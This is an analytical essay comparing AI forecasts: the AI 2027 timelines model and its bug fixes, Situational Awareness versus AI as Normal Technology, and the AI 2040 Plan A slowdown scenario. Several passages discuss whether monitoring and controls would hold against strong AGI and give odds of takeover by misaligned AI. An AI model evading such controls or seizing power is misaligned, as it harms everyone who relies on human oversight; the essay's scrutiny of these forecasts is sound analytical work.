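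The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed to grow at a steady percentage rate, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had research running at 3.06 times its normal speed instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug moved his median about nine months later.

titotal had shown that the accelerating curve, combined with the speed-up from AI, fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. Fixing the bug also made that curve fit much better and the constant-doubling curve fit the oldest measurements worse. The team say they "got lucky", since they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it.

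AI 2027 included a graph of rising time horizons, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later pointed to new AI models that landed near its curve. titotal discovered that the curve did not come from the timelines model. The team had drawn a simplified version using another formula, and they later found a bug in that too. They apologised, but argued that the real model predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked even better for short timelines. That may be so, but readers who thought a forecast was coming true were comparing the data with an illustration. The team also accepts that the results were mostly evidence that horizons were doubling quickly, and provided little evidence about whether each doubling was taking less time than the last.

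### Whether a flawed model is worth using

titotal's broader conclusion was that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. They sketched six curves that could each claim to fit the data, with superhuman coders arriving within a year, in ten years or never. Lifland and colleagues liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

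They disagree about what to do next. Lifland uses the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AGI because it is speculative means choosing as if it were far away, while avoiding every long commitment means choosing as if it were near. So refusing to forecast is not neutral, and Lifland thinks a rough model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by an outside blogger, praises titotal's work but defends acting on imperfect models. The blogger had already tried the simulation with the chance of acceleration set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious.

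Lifland is right that everyone has to act on some view of the future, but this justifies using the model more than it justifies how the team presented it. Readers who see simulations, code and probability curves may reasonably assume that the dates came from data. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had earlier hesitated to add one because he feared that some readers would dismiss the work as useless, though he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. The disclaimer would have been most useful in April, when almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

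### Why the title used the modal year

Even before any corrections, the team's median forecasts were later than the date in the story, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's was later than his models' results because he thought factors outside the models were more likely to delay AI than to speed it up.

This is consistent with 2027 being the most likely single year. A milestone can't arrive earlier than today, but it can take decades, so the probabilities trail off slowly over later years. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2029, the first year by which the probabilities add up to more than half. A story set in 2027 has the best chance of getting the year right, but she still gives it an 80% chance of being wrong.

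An author who has to choose one year for a story can defend choosing the mode. With a distribution of this shape, however, the mode is earlier than the authors expect events to be, and a title that gives only the year doesn't tell readers so. The authors explained this first in the footnote, whose original wording ("something like our mode") *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* preserves, and then in the front-page notice of November 2025, where Kokotajlo and colleagues call their medians "somewhat longer". "Somewhat" describes Kokotajlo's gap of about a year well enough, but it fits Lifland's gap of about three years less well, since the story takes less than three years to reach the vote.

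### The revisions since publication

Lifland first revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns to research, and it alone delayed the median of the time-horizon method by 13 months. In the revised model, acceleration started immediately in only a quarter of the runs and became more likely as horizons grew. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the changes together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the other method. Fixing the bug that titotal's work exposed then moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

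On 31 December 2025 the team released a rebuilt model that covers both timelines and takeoff. It drops RE-Bench but keeps a slightly gentler version of the accelerating curve. Progress along the curve now depends on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and each doubling of the horizon typically needs 8% less effective compute than the last. The milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

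In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward again, partly because METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements. These are the two main forecasters' overall medians:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Before the April 2026 update (automated coder) | late 2029 | early 2032 |
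| April 2026 (automated coder) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The milestones differ, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. Still, after a year of corrections and new data, both men had returned close to their original forecasts. The debate over the curve also continued. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, had a segment on when time horizons become infinite.

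These revisions count against the simplest version of the charge that the team fixed its conclusion in advance. People determined to defend 2027 would not have paid critics to find mistakes and then published medians that were two or more years later. We should also expect honest forecasters to revise in both directions. If every revision had made the dates later, an observer could have predicted the next one, and the team should already have made it.

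But two reversals are a small sample, and forecasters can respond to evidence while starting from a view that leans one way. Kokotajlo says the story was first set in 2027 because of his own median forecast, and that the team built the published model alongside the story, mostly as a check. He says they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland says he tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but probably did so to some extent.

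The early mistakes are some evidence of this, because the bug and the missing diminishing returns both made the model predict AI too early, close to when the team already expected it. People tend to check a surprising result more carefully than one that looks right, so errors that agree with their expectations last longer. The evidence is weak because there were few large errors and titotal, at least, was a sceptic looking for reasons to doubt early dates. Mistakes in this field can also make forecasts too late. Lifland and colleagues mention an earlier takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key inputs moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030.

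Revisions have moved the dates by a year or two at a time, but all of them have kept the accelerating curve. The team even grew more confident in the curve during the months when Lifland's median was getting later. That is hard to explain as an attempt to protect a date, but it doesn't show whether the model's builders would have chosen the same curve if they had started out expecting AGI in 2050.

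## Situational Awareness and AI as Normal Technology

Some forecasters do start out expecting AI to change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, explain that view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published the month AI 2027 came out. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. It predicts AGI around 2027 and a government project to build superintelligence. Both documents combine forecasts with policy recommendations, so readers can ask whether the recommendations follow from the forecasts or whether someone could accept one and reject the other.

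### How Aschenbrenner gets from computing power to AGI

In his opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner starts from estimates that the computing power behind leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms had added about as much again. Together, the two came to between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, or a 100,000-fold increase.

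Even this step involves some choice. Two trends that each add half an order of magnitude a year add up to four orders of magnitude over four years, a factor of 10,000. To reach five, he must either count the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 or assume a training cluster costing over $100 billion. He called that cluster plausible and a smaller one very likely.

The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument has no unit of measurement. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues that another jump of the same size could produce the equal of an expert with a PhD. He admits that the comparison is flawed. His best support is the poor record of people who doubted such jumps. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them, and machine-learning researchers predicted little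 progress in a survey. A year later, the best models solved half.

A model that passes exams can still do a job poorly, so "Situational Awareness" also relies on "unhobbling", which means giving models memory, the use of a computer and time to think, until a chatbot becomes a "drop-in remote worker". It concedes that this is the hardest part of its forecast to quantify.

He was also open about the main threat to his forecast, which was that AI companies were running out of internet text to train on. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but guessed that the companies would solve the problem, partly because industry insiders were confident. His wording gets stronger as the chapter goes on. At the start he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and near the end he says "We are on course" for it. The first phrase could describe a 20% chance, while the second sounds like more than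 half. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities. Readers therefore can't tell which he meant. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### Where the trend ends and political judgement begins

After AGI, the forecast depends less and less on measured trends:

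| Step | Aschenbrenner's date | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computing power grows 100,000-fold | End of 2027 | Measured trends, extended |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | The comparison with schoolchildren, and unhobbling |
| Washington starts "The Project" | 2027–28 | Two historical precedents |
| AI compresses a decade of research into a year or less | Under way by 2028–29 | An estimate of how many AI researchers could run at once |
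| Superintelligence | 2030 | All the steps above |

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project, which he calls The Project, includes a political judgement. He expected superintelligence to decide wars, and China to steal it or build its own. He thought the American government would respond by bringing the leading companies into one national effort, perhaps through defence contracts, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. In the chapter of that name, he describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". Yet he writes six times in one paragraph, with small variations, that "we will need the government". Elsewhere he combines the prediction and the political judgement in one sentence, writing that the AGI effort "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project".

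*Situational Awareness* supports the descriptive claim with two earlier cases in which Washington acted late. In March 2020, Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb project began with $6,000 for the physicist Enrico Fermi and became a full-scale effort two years later. These are fair examples, but the government did act in both. A proper sample would also include dangers that officials foresaw and neglected.

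He then argues that if the project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories. This holds only if an early project doesn't provoke the race it is supposed to win. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he makes AI a national security matter largely by describing it as one. It also faults him for neglecting the option of a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. He does propose sharing the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects, but under American leadership.

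The forecast may also have influenced the policy debate it predicted. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits his "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. It notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later recommended one for AGI. If The Project ever starts, it will be hard to tell how much his forecast helped to cause it rather than just predicting it.

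### What an investment fund shows

Aschenbrenner had money at stake. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Axios mentioned the firm in its first sentence about him in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so readers could learn of his financial interest within weeks of the essay's publication.

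The fund is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it can't show that the forecast is false. A person who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would quite likely invest on that basis, so the belief may have come before the fund. Investing is also some evidence of sincerity, because being wrong costs money.

However, an investor in AI can profit if the forecast comes true, or if enough other people come to believe it while he holds the shares. A bet with another forecaster on a date pays only if the forecast comes true. *Situational Awareness* told readers that "barely anyone is pricing all this in", which is a claim about undervalued assets as well as about technology.

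The interest can't change published estimates of computing power, which anyone can look up, but it could more easily affect his guess that companies would get past the data shortage. For that guess, he relied on the confidence of insiders, many of whom also stood to gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake, though a different one. They renamed their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and plan a book on the thesis for 2027, so they would find it embarrassing to announce that they were wrong. This doesn't refute their thesis, just as Aschenbrenner's fund doesn't refute his.

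### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the statement "AI is normal technology" describes present AI as a tool, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and prescribes that people treat it as one. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI will be unimportant. They aim to describe the median outcome, but attach no probabilities to it.

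Some of these three claims could be true while others are false. AI could be a tool today and stop being one in ten years. It could also stay a tool only because people insisted on keeping control of it, in which case the prediction depends on governments and companies following the prescription.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its prediction on a distinction between methods, applications and adoption. A new method, such as a better language model, does little for the economy until somebody turns it into a product and people and organisations change how they work to use it. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen, so a sudden jump in methods doesn't produce a sudden jump in output.

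"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines and retrained their workers, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. For AI, the paper cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

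"AI as Normal Technology" predicts even slower progress where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had learned to predict sepsis partly from doctors' own diagnoses. Self-driving cars needed over two decades of trials on real roads, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

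*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument about superintelligence on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. The paper treats AI as another such tool, so it compares AI with people who use AI, and questions whether AI can be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. It accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But it argues that people would lose control only if those capabilities turned into power, and that they can prevent this with audits, monitoring, limited access and systems that shut down safely.

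The difference between what AI can do alone and what people can do with AI is the most useful idea in "AI as Normal Technology", and also the easiest to overstate. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that a person with a chess program plays hardly better than the program alone, since the person does best by following its advice, but it treats such cases as rare. If they are common, the human in the team adds little beyond formal approval, and the difference no longer protects anyone.

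### The policy of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. They would defend against AI-written phishing emails with better filters and safer browsers, and against AI-assisted bioterrorism by screening orders for dangerous materials. They reject nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and fails completely once someone leaks a model.

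"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience measures by whether they would still help if its forecast is wrong. Support for democratic institutions, money for risk research, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers should help whatever AI becomes. Releasing models openly and promoting competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper still recommends these two measures, but cautiously and with preparations to change course.

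The contrast with Aschenbrenner is sharpest when set out by premise:

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Best guide to the future | Growth in computing power and algorithms | The spread of earlier technologies |
| Main limit on AI's impact | What the models can do | How fast organisations change |
| AI that does AI research | A decade of progress in a year or less | Gradually increasing automation |
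| Rivalry with China | The central danger | No clear reason for a race on safety |
| Who should hold powerful AI | A government-led coalition | Many people and organisations |

The row on China does not show that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and would need a separate analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but Aschenbrenner's case for The Project is mostly military. A reader could accept everything they say about AI in hospitals and factories and still agree with him about its military use.

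A year before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Aschenbrenner answered the argument that AI will diffuse slowly. He agreed that businesses would have to work hard to integrate early, incomplete AI products. But he thought a drop-in AI remote worker would need no new workflow, so companies might skip those products and adopt it quickly. He also accepted that regulation could delay AI in medicine and law, but argued that this would not matter once AI could automate AI research. An AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and that AI has to acquire it through slow experience in each industry. Their reply is stronger for accounting than for AI research, where employers build the models and can record much of the work.

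### Whether the policies follow from the forecasts

Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the technology, his case for The Project also depends on the premises that China would not keep an agreement and that the American government would handle superintelligence better than private companies. He makes a serious case for the second, arguing that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". This argument is about institutions, so growth in computing power has no bearing on it. Someone who accepts his exact timeline could still prefer a treaty or a pause.

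If AI develops slowly, The Project loses most of its justification. Aschenbrenner accepts this when he says that regulation may suit worlds with slower progress. His policy therefore depends heavily on his forecast, though it doesn't follow from the forecast alone.

The resilience policies in *AI as Normal Technology* hold up better under a forecast of faster progress, because most of them were designed to. But policies that would still help may not be enough. Whistleblower protection, for example, would be worth having if a company were months away from superintelligence, though nobody who expected that would make it the centre of their policy.

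The slow forecast also doesn't establish that resilience is the right policy. The writer Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy, where growth has been average and American unemployment is below 5%, but he still thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't settle the matter, because attackers, unlike companies, don't have to reorganise before they can benefit from AI. Their case against strict controls depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which is a separate forecast.

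A small calculation with invented numbers shows why people can share a forecast and differ on policy. Let p be the probability of an uncontrollable superintelligence, B the good that strict controls would do in that case, and C the harm they would do if AI is normal. Controls are worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

If B is 190 and C is 10, the threshold is 5%. If B is only 30 and C is still 10, the threshold is 25%. Two people who both put p at 10% but differ in this way on B will choose opposite policies, even though they agree about the future.

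Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because they see no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to estimate p. They add that the other quantities depend on values. Some people count all the lives that extinction would prevent, while others think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor say they hold the second view. But a government without an estimate of p must still decide whether to impose controls, and either way it acts as if p were on one side of the threshold.

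### What the two camps agreed on in November 2025

Members of the two camps debated several times, and the AI 2027 team, the AI Futures Project, also published a largely uncompromising reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team called the disagreement "paradigmatic". It expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, in a loop that would make calculations about AI's limits irrelevant.

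In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), on the blog of Asterisk magazine. It lists eleven points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

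The most important point on which both sides agree is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

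All five expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the three who co-wrote AI 2027 agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. All five also agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that governments need more technical expertise, and that AI should not control critical systems. They thought it would be dangerous if a company's AI rapidly improved itself in secret.

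The remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI automates AI research. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, expect rapid acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on real-world experience, which better programming can't replace. The two sides therefore differ about safety too. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think controls such as monitoring will fail against strong AGI unless developers have solved alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more.

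Narayanan's statements about how much AI self-improvement would matter vary in caution. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes him as saying that it would be no exception to the usual patterns of slow change. A footnote to the joint essay repeats a more cautious statement by him and Kapoor, that their whole thesis might be wrong and that self-improving AI would make this more likely. The statements are compatible, since they can expect slow change and still say what would count against that expectation. The footnote is more useful to anyone trying to check their claims.

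The joint essay shows that two groups with opposed worldviews can agree on a substantial list of policies. It also shows that the next few years may provide little evidence about which group is right. If both expect roughly the same events until 2029, those events can't favour one view over the other, however accurate the predictions are. Kapoor and colleagues recognised this and said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

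### What each side has said since

The AI 2027 team has been comparing its scenario with events and, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as it had predicted. According to the same discussion, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the team had predicted. The second figure matters more here because the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is about that speed-up, and it is early evidence in their favour. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI 2027 does not predict a steep rise until 2027. In April 2026 the team also moved its predicted dates for automated coding earlier.

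In their reply to Thompson, which they apparently wrote in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan keep their forecast of slow economic change but sound more worried about misuse. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and say restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They still reject strict controls as a long-term answer, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

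They have also softened their opposition to some controls. In 2025 they listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation measures governments should reject. In the newer essay they call American chip controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubt such controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. This looks more like an adjustment to circumstances than a change of worldview.

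The larger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the government has not adopted their policy of resilience. They see no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame the government's excessive procedure and many veto points, and warn that if it doesn't invest in resilience, it may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures. Aschenbrenner likewise called Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and left open whether The Project would be competent. Both policies depend on the American government performing much better than their proponents think it usually does.

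### Whether open advocacy makes a forecast easier to check

Readers who know what an author wants can tell which premises to examine first. A reader who knows that Aschenbrenner favours a government project will closely examine his claim that private companies can't keep secrets from China. Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of concentrated power gives readers a reason to check their claim that AI helps defenders. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, praises their title, "AI as Normal Technology", as a possible "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" for sceptics, which is a good reason to examine what prediction the phrase stands for.

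Dates and measurable outcomes make a forecast checkable, and "AI as Normal Technology", which is more open about its advocacy, has fewer of them than "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner, who insists that his main claim is descriptive, predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028, so he will have been wrong if there is none by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor speak of "decades". Their most precise predictions are that AI won't meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can test both predictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the wording still needs care, for example over how much allowance to make for human impatience.

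Combining a forecast with advocacy also gives authors a way to excuse a failed forecast. A recommendation can't turn out false, so if The Project never starts, Aschenbrenner can say that it should have. If people lose control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that nobody followed their advice. Success would also be ambiguous, because a well-prepared society would suffer fewer disasters, and this could look like proof that AI had been normal all along.

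Authors can best guard against such retreats by saying which of their policies they would drop if the forecast failed. Narayanan and Kapoor do this when they single out open models as a measure that could backfire with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner does it more briefly when he says that regulation might be enough if progress is slow. None of them says how much evidence would make them change course, or by what date.

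## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommendation written as a forecast

AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, is a policy proposal written as a year-by-year story. The authors say openly which policy they want and have published odds on whether governments will adopt it and whether it would work. Few advocates do either. But the story mixes what the authors want with what they expect.

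### The deal and the delay

The AI 2040 website keeps changing, and Ryuta Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide produced with the help of AI, describes the site as it stood on 4 October 2026. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election. The next year, the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, and China accepts.

Neither country trusts the other, so they base the deal on things inspectors can count. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country inspects the other's sites. All new training runs stop while engineers install devices that can detect forbidden training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

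Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments gain time by preventing any explosion in AI capabilities. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. And the countries keep the new progress reversible, in case the deal fails. Kokotajlo explained these principles in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox summarised.

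AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and the countries pause there to work on alignment. In 2040 they start handing control to AIs they have learned to trust, and carefully resume progress toward superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The default date of 2030 comes from Larsen, who, when the team started writing, gave roughly even odds to things going that fast or faster. Kokotajlo expects events to move sooner, and Rodriguez and Cox report that his median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that timeline, the president in the story would propose the deal after the event it is meant to prevent. The authors say they want something like Plan A soon because they don't know how much time is left, but a reader who takes the dates literally would wait too long.

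### What the authors want, expect and concede

Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that, as a rule of the plot, America "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that is in their interest. The team therefore didn't have to explain why a president would propose the deal, but they did have to find believable reasons for China to accept it. Their main reasons are that China also fears losing control of AI and that it is currently behind, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

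The AI Futures Project labels Plan A in three different ways. In the launch post, it denies that Plan A is a prediction. In the description stored in the website's code, which search engines can display, it calls Plan A a "forecast and recommendation". On the front page, it calls Plan A "primarily" a recommendation and treats only the plan's effects as predictions.

These labels are compatible if AI 2040 is a conditional forecast, a claim of the form "if governments do X, Y will happen". Such a claim can be sincere, but nobody can check it unless governments do X, and the authors think governments probably won't.

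The larger difficulty is that carrying out the plan isn't a single event in 2029. America has to keep choosing well for eleven years, for example by pausing in 2035 when it could race ahead. So the predicted effects depend on a long series of further recommendations. Individual parts of the story have quite different standing:

| Part of the story | Its standing |
|---|---|
| America proposes the deal | Recommended, and guaranteed by the rule of the plot |
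| China accepts | Meant to be plausible |
| The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Predicted with the team's economic model, which they call uncertain |
| Americans get far larger payments than foreigners | "A concession to political reality" |
| AI starts improving explosively soon after the 2040 handover | Chosen "for narrative flow", in Alexander's words |

Readers have to collect these explanations from the main text, its footnotes and Alexander's blog. Adding a label beside each event in the story would have taken little work.

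### The odds of success

Lifland compared Plan A with other ways America could respond, and Hamamoto reports the figures. The odds that each plan happens are shown as the range of five authors' estimates. The last two columns are Lifland's own median estimates, which assume that America starts attempting the plan in early 2029.

| Plan | What America does | Odds of it happening | No takeover by misaligned AI | A great future |
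|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Plan S, which would halt frontier AI indefinitely, has no row because he gave no such estimates for it.

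Rodriguez and Cox put the odds of adoption at 5–20%, rather than 3–15%, but their figure covers Plan A "or something like it", which should be more likely than Plan A alone. Kokotajlo had also already changed his mind about the odds, according to Lawfare, which introduced an interview with him by promising to ask why.

The estimates of catastrophe are harder to reconcile. According to Hamamoto, the individual authors put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A at 70–81%, which leaves a risk of 19–30%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A was roughly 15%. A total catastrophe presumably includes a takeover, so its probability should be at least as high as that of a takeover. Kokotajlo may have had in mind a version of Plan A that governments carry out well. Either way, the authors recommend a plan that they think could easily kill everyone, and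 Kokotajlo compares it to Russian roulette.

The team also estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, as the newsletter writer Dave Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that they prefer Plan A to a halt partly because they expect a halt to fall apart within years or decades. Their own estimate weakens this argument, since Plan A may well fall apart too. Their better argument is that Plan A would have produced more safety research by the time it failed.

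Multiplying the probability of adoption by Lifland's 42% gives only about a 1% to 6% chance of reaching a great future through Plan A. (His estimate should already account for the deal breaking down, so we don't need to deduct the 48% again.) The hopeful story is therefore very unlikely, and "AI 2040: Plan A" doesn't claim otherwise.

It may still be a good recommendation. On Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for shifting it to Plan C+, domestic regulation. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better use of effort unless domestic regulation is more than about twice as easy to achieve. It could well be, because Plan A requires a deal between two governments that distrust each other.

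### What scenario scrutiny can find

"AI 2040: Plan A" is a story instead of an ordinary policy paper because the AI Futures Project believes in what it calls scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by writing a detailed and plausible scenario in which it succeeds. The group thinks most AI proposals fail this test because their supporters would find the scenario hard to write or would notice side effects they had overlooked. It also thinks the test is rare because advocates gain nothing by exposing flaws in their own proposals. As precedents, it cites military planning for a war over Taiwan and the exercises of pandemic-preparedness offices.

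Writing a recommendation as a forecast can reveal its deadlines, and Alexander lists several for the slowdown. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips, and the team calculates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to turn those into a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a small laboratory could eventually train a dangerous model, and inspectors couldn't find every small laboratory. Treaties also weaken over time. So the countries have to finish their safety work within a decade or two.

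The fourth principle also came from thinking through the other three. Kokotajlo points out that if countries slow research while data centres keep growing, a broken deal would start a new race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The team proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. In the story, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, each within reach of the other's military. The solution is strange, but it addresses a real problem that a two-page policy brief could easily have missed.

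The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the problem remains. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a largely favourable review, quotes his worry that the added computing power is "dry tinder". If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosive takeoff, Plan A could make one possible. The reviewer replies that the world would also know more about alignment by then. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how fast alignment research progresses.

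Scenario scrutiny is weaker when the people who apply it already like the policy. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, had ranked Plan A first among Plans A to E well before the story appeared. Greenblatt (2025) gave the risk of an AI takeover as 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which companies make almost no effort on safety. Writing the story doesn't seem to have made Plan A look safer to the team, since the lowest risk that any author now gives for it is 19%. The two estimates may define the plan differently, though.

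### Friedman's objection

Friedman accepts that AI 2040: Plan A is honest about the odds, but he objects that a stress test "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". In the story, a president decides to act, and within about three years America has reorganised its data centres, admitted Chinese inspectors and committed itself to a decade of restraint. In reality, private companies own the data centres, courts hear their claims, Congress controls the money, and the Senate has to consent to treaties.

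Friedman also doubts that the United States and China could agree on terms, since they can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should be ahead afterwards. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Friedman thinks Washington would refuse those concessions. If America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Inspections can't solve this problem because they only show whether a country is complying, without giving it a reason to continue.

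"AI 2040: Plan A" has a partial defence. Just as an engineer can ask whether a bridge would carry traffic without first asking whether the council will pay for it, it is reasonable to ask whether Plan A would work if a president wanted it, and to estimate separately how likely that is. The team did both, and its estimate of 3–15% is modest.

But the defence covers only the decision to begin. A bridge needs the council's vote only once, whereas the deal has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Whether American support would last is one of the main things a test of the plan should examine, but the rule of the plot settles it in advance. AI 2040: Plan A does consider breakdown, as its estimate of 48% shows, but leaves it out of the story, where most readers would have seen it.

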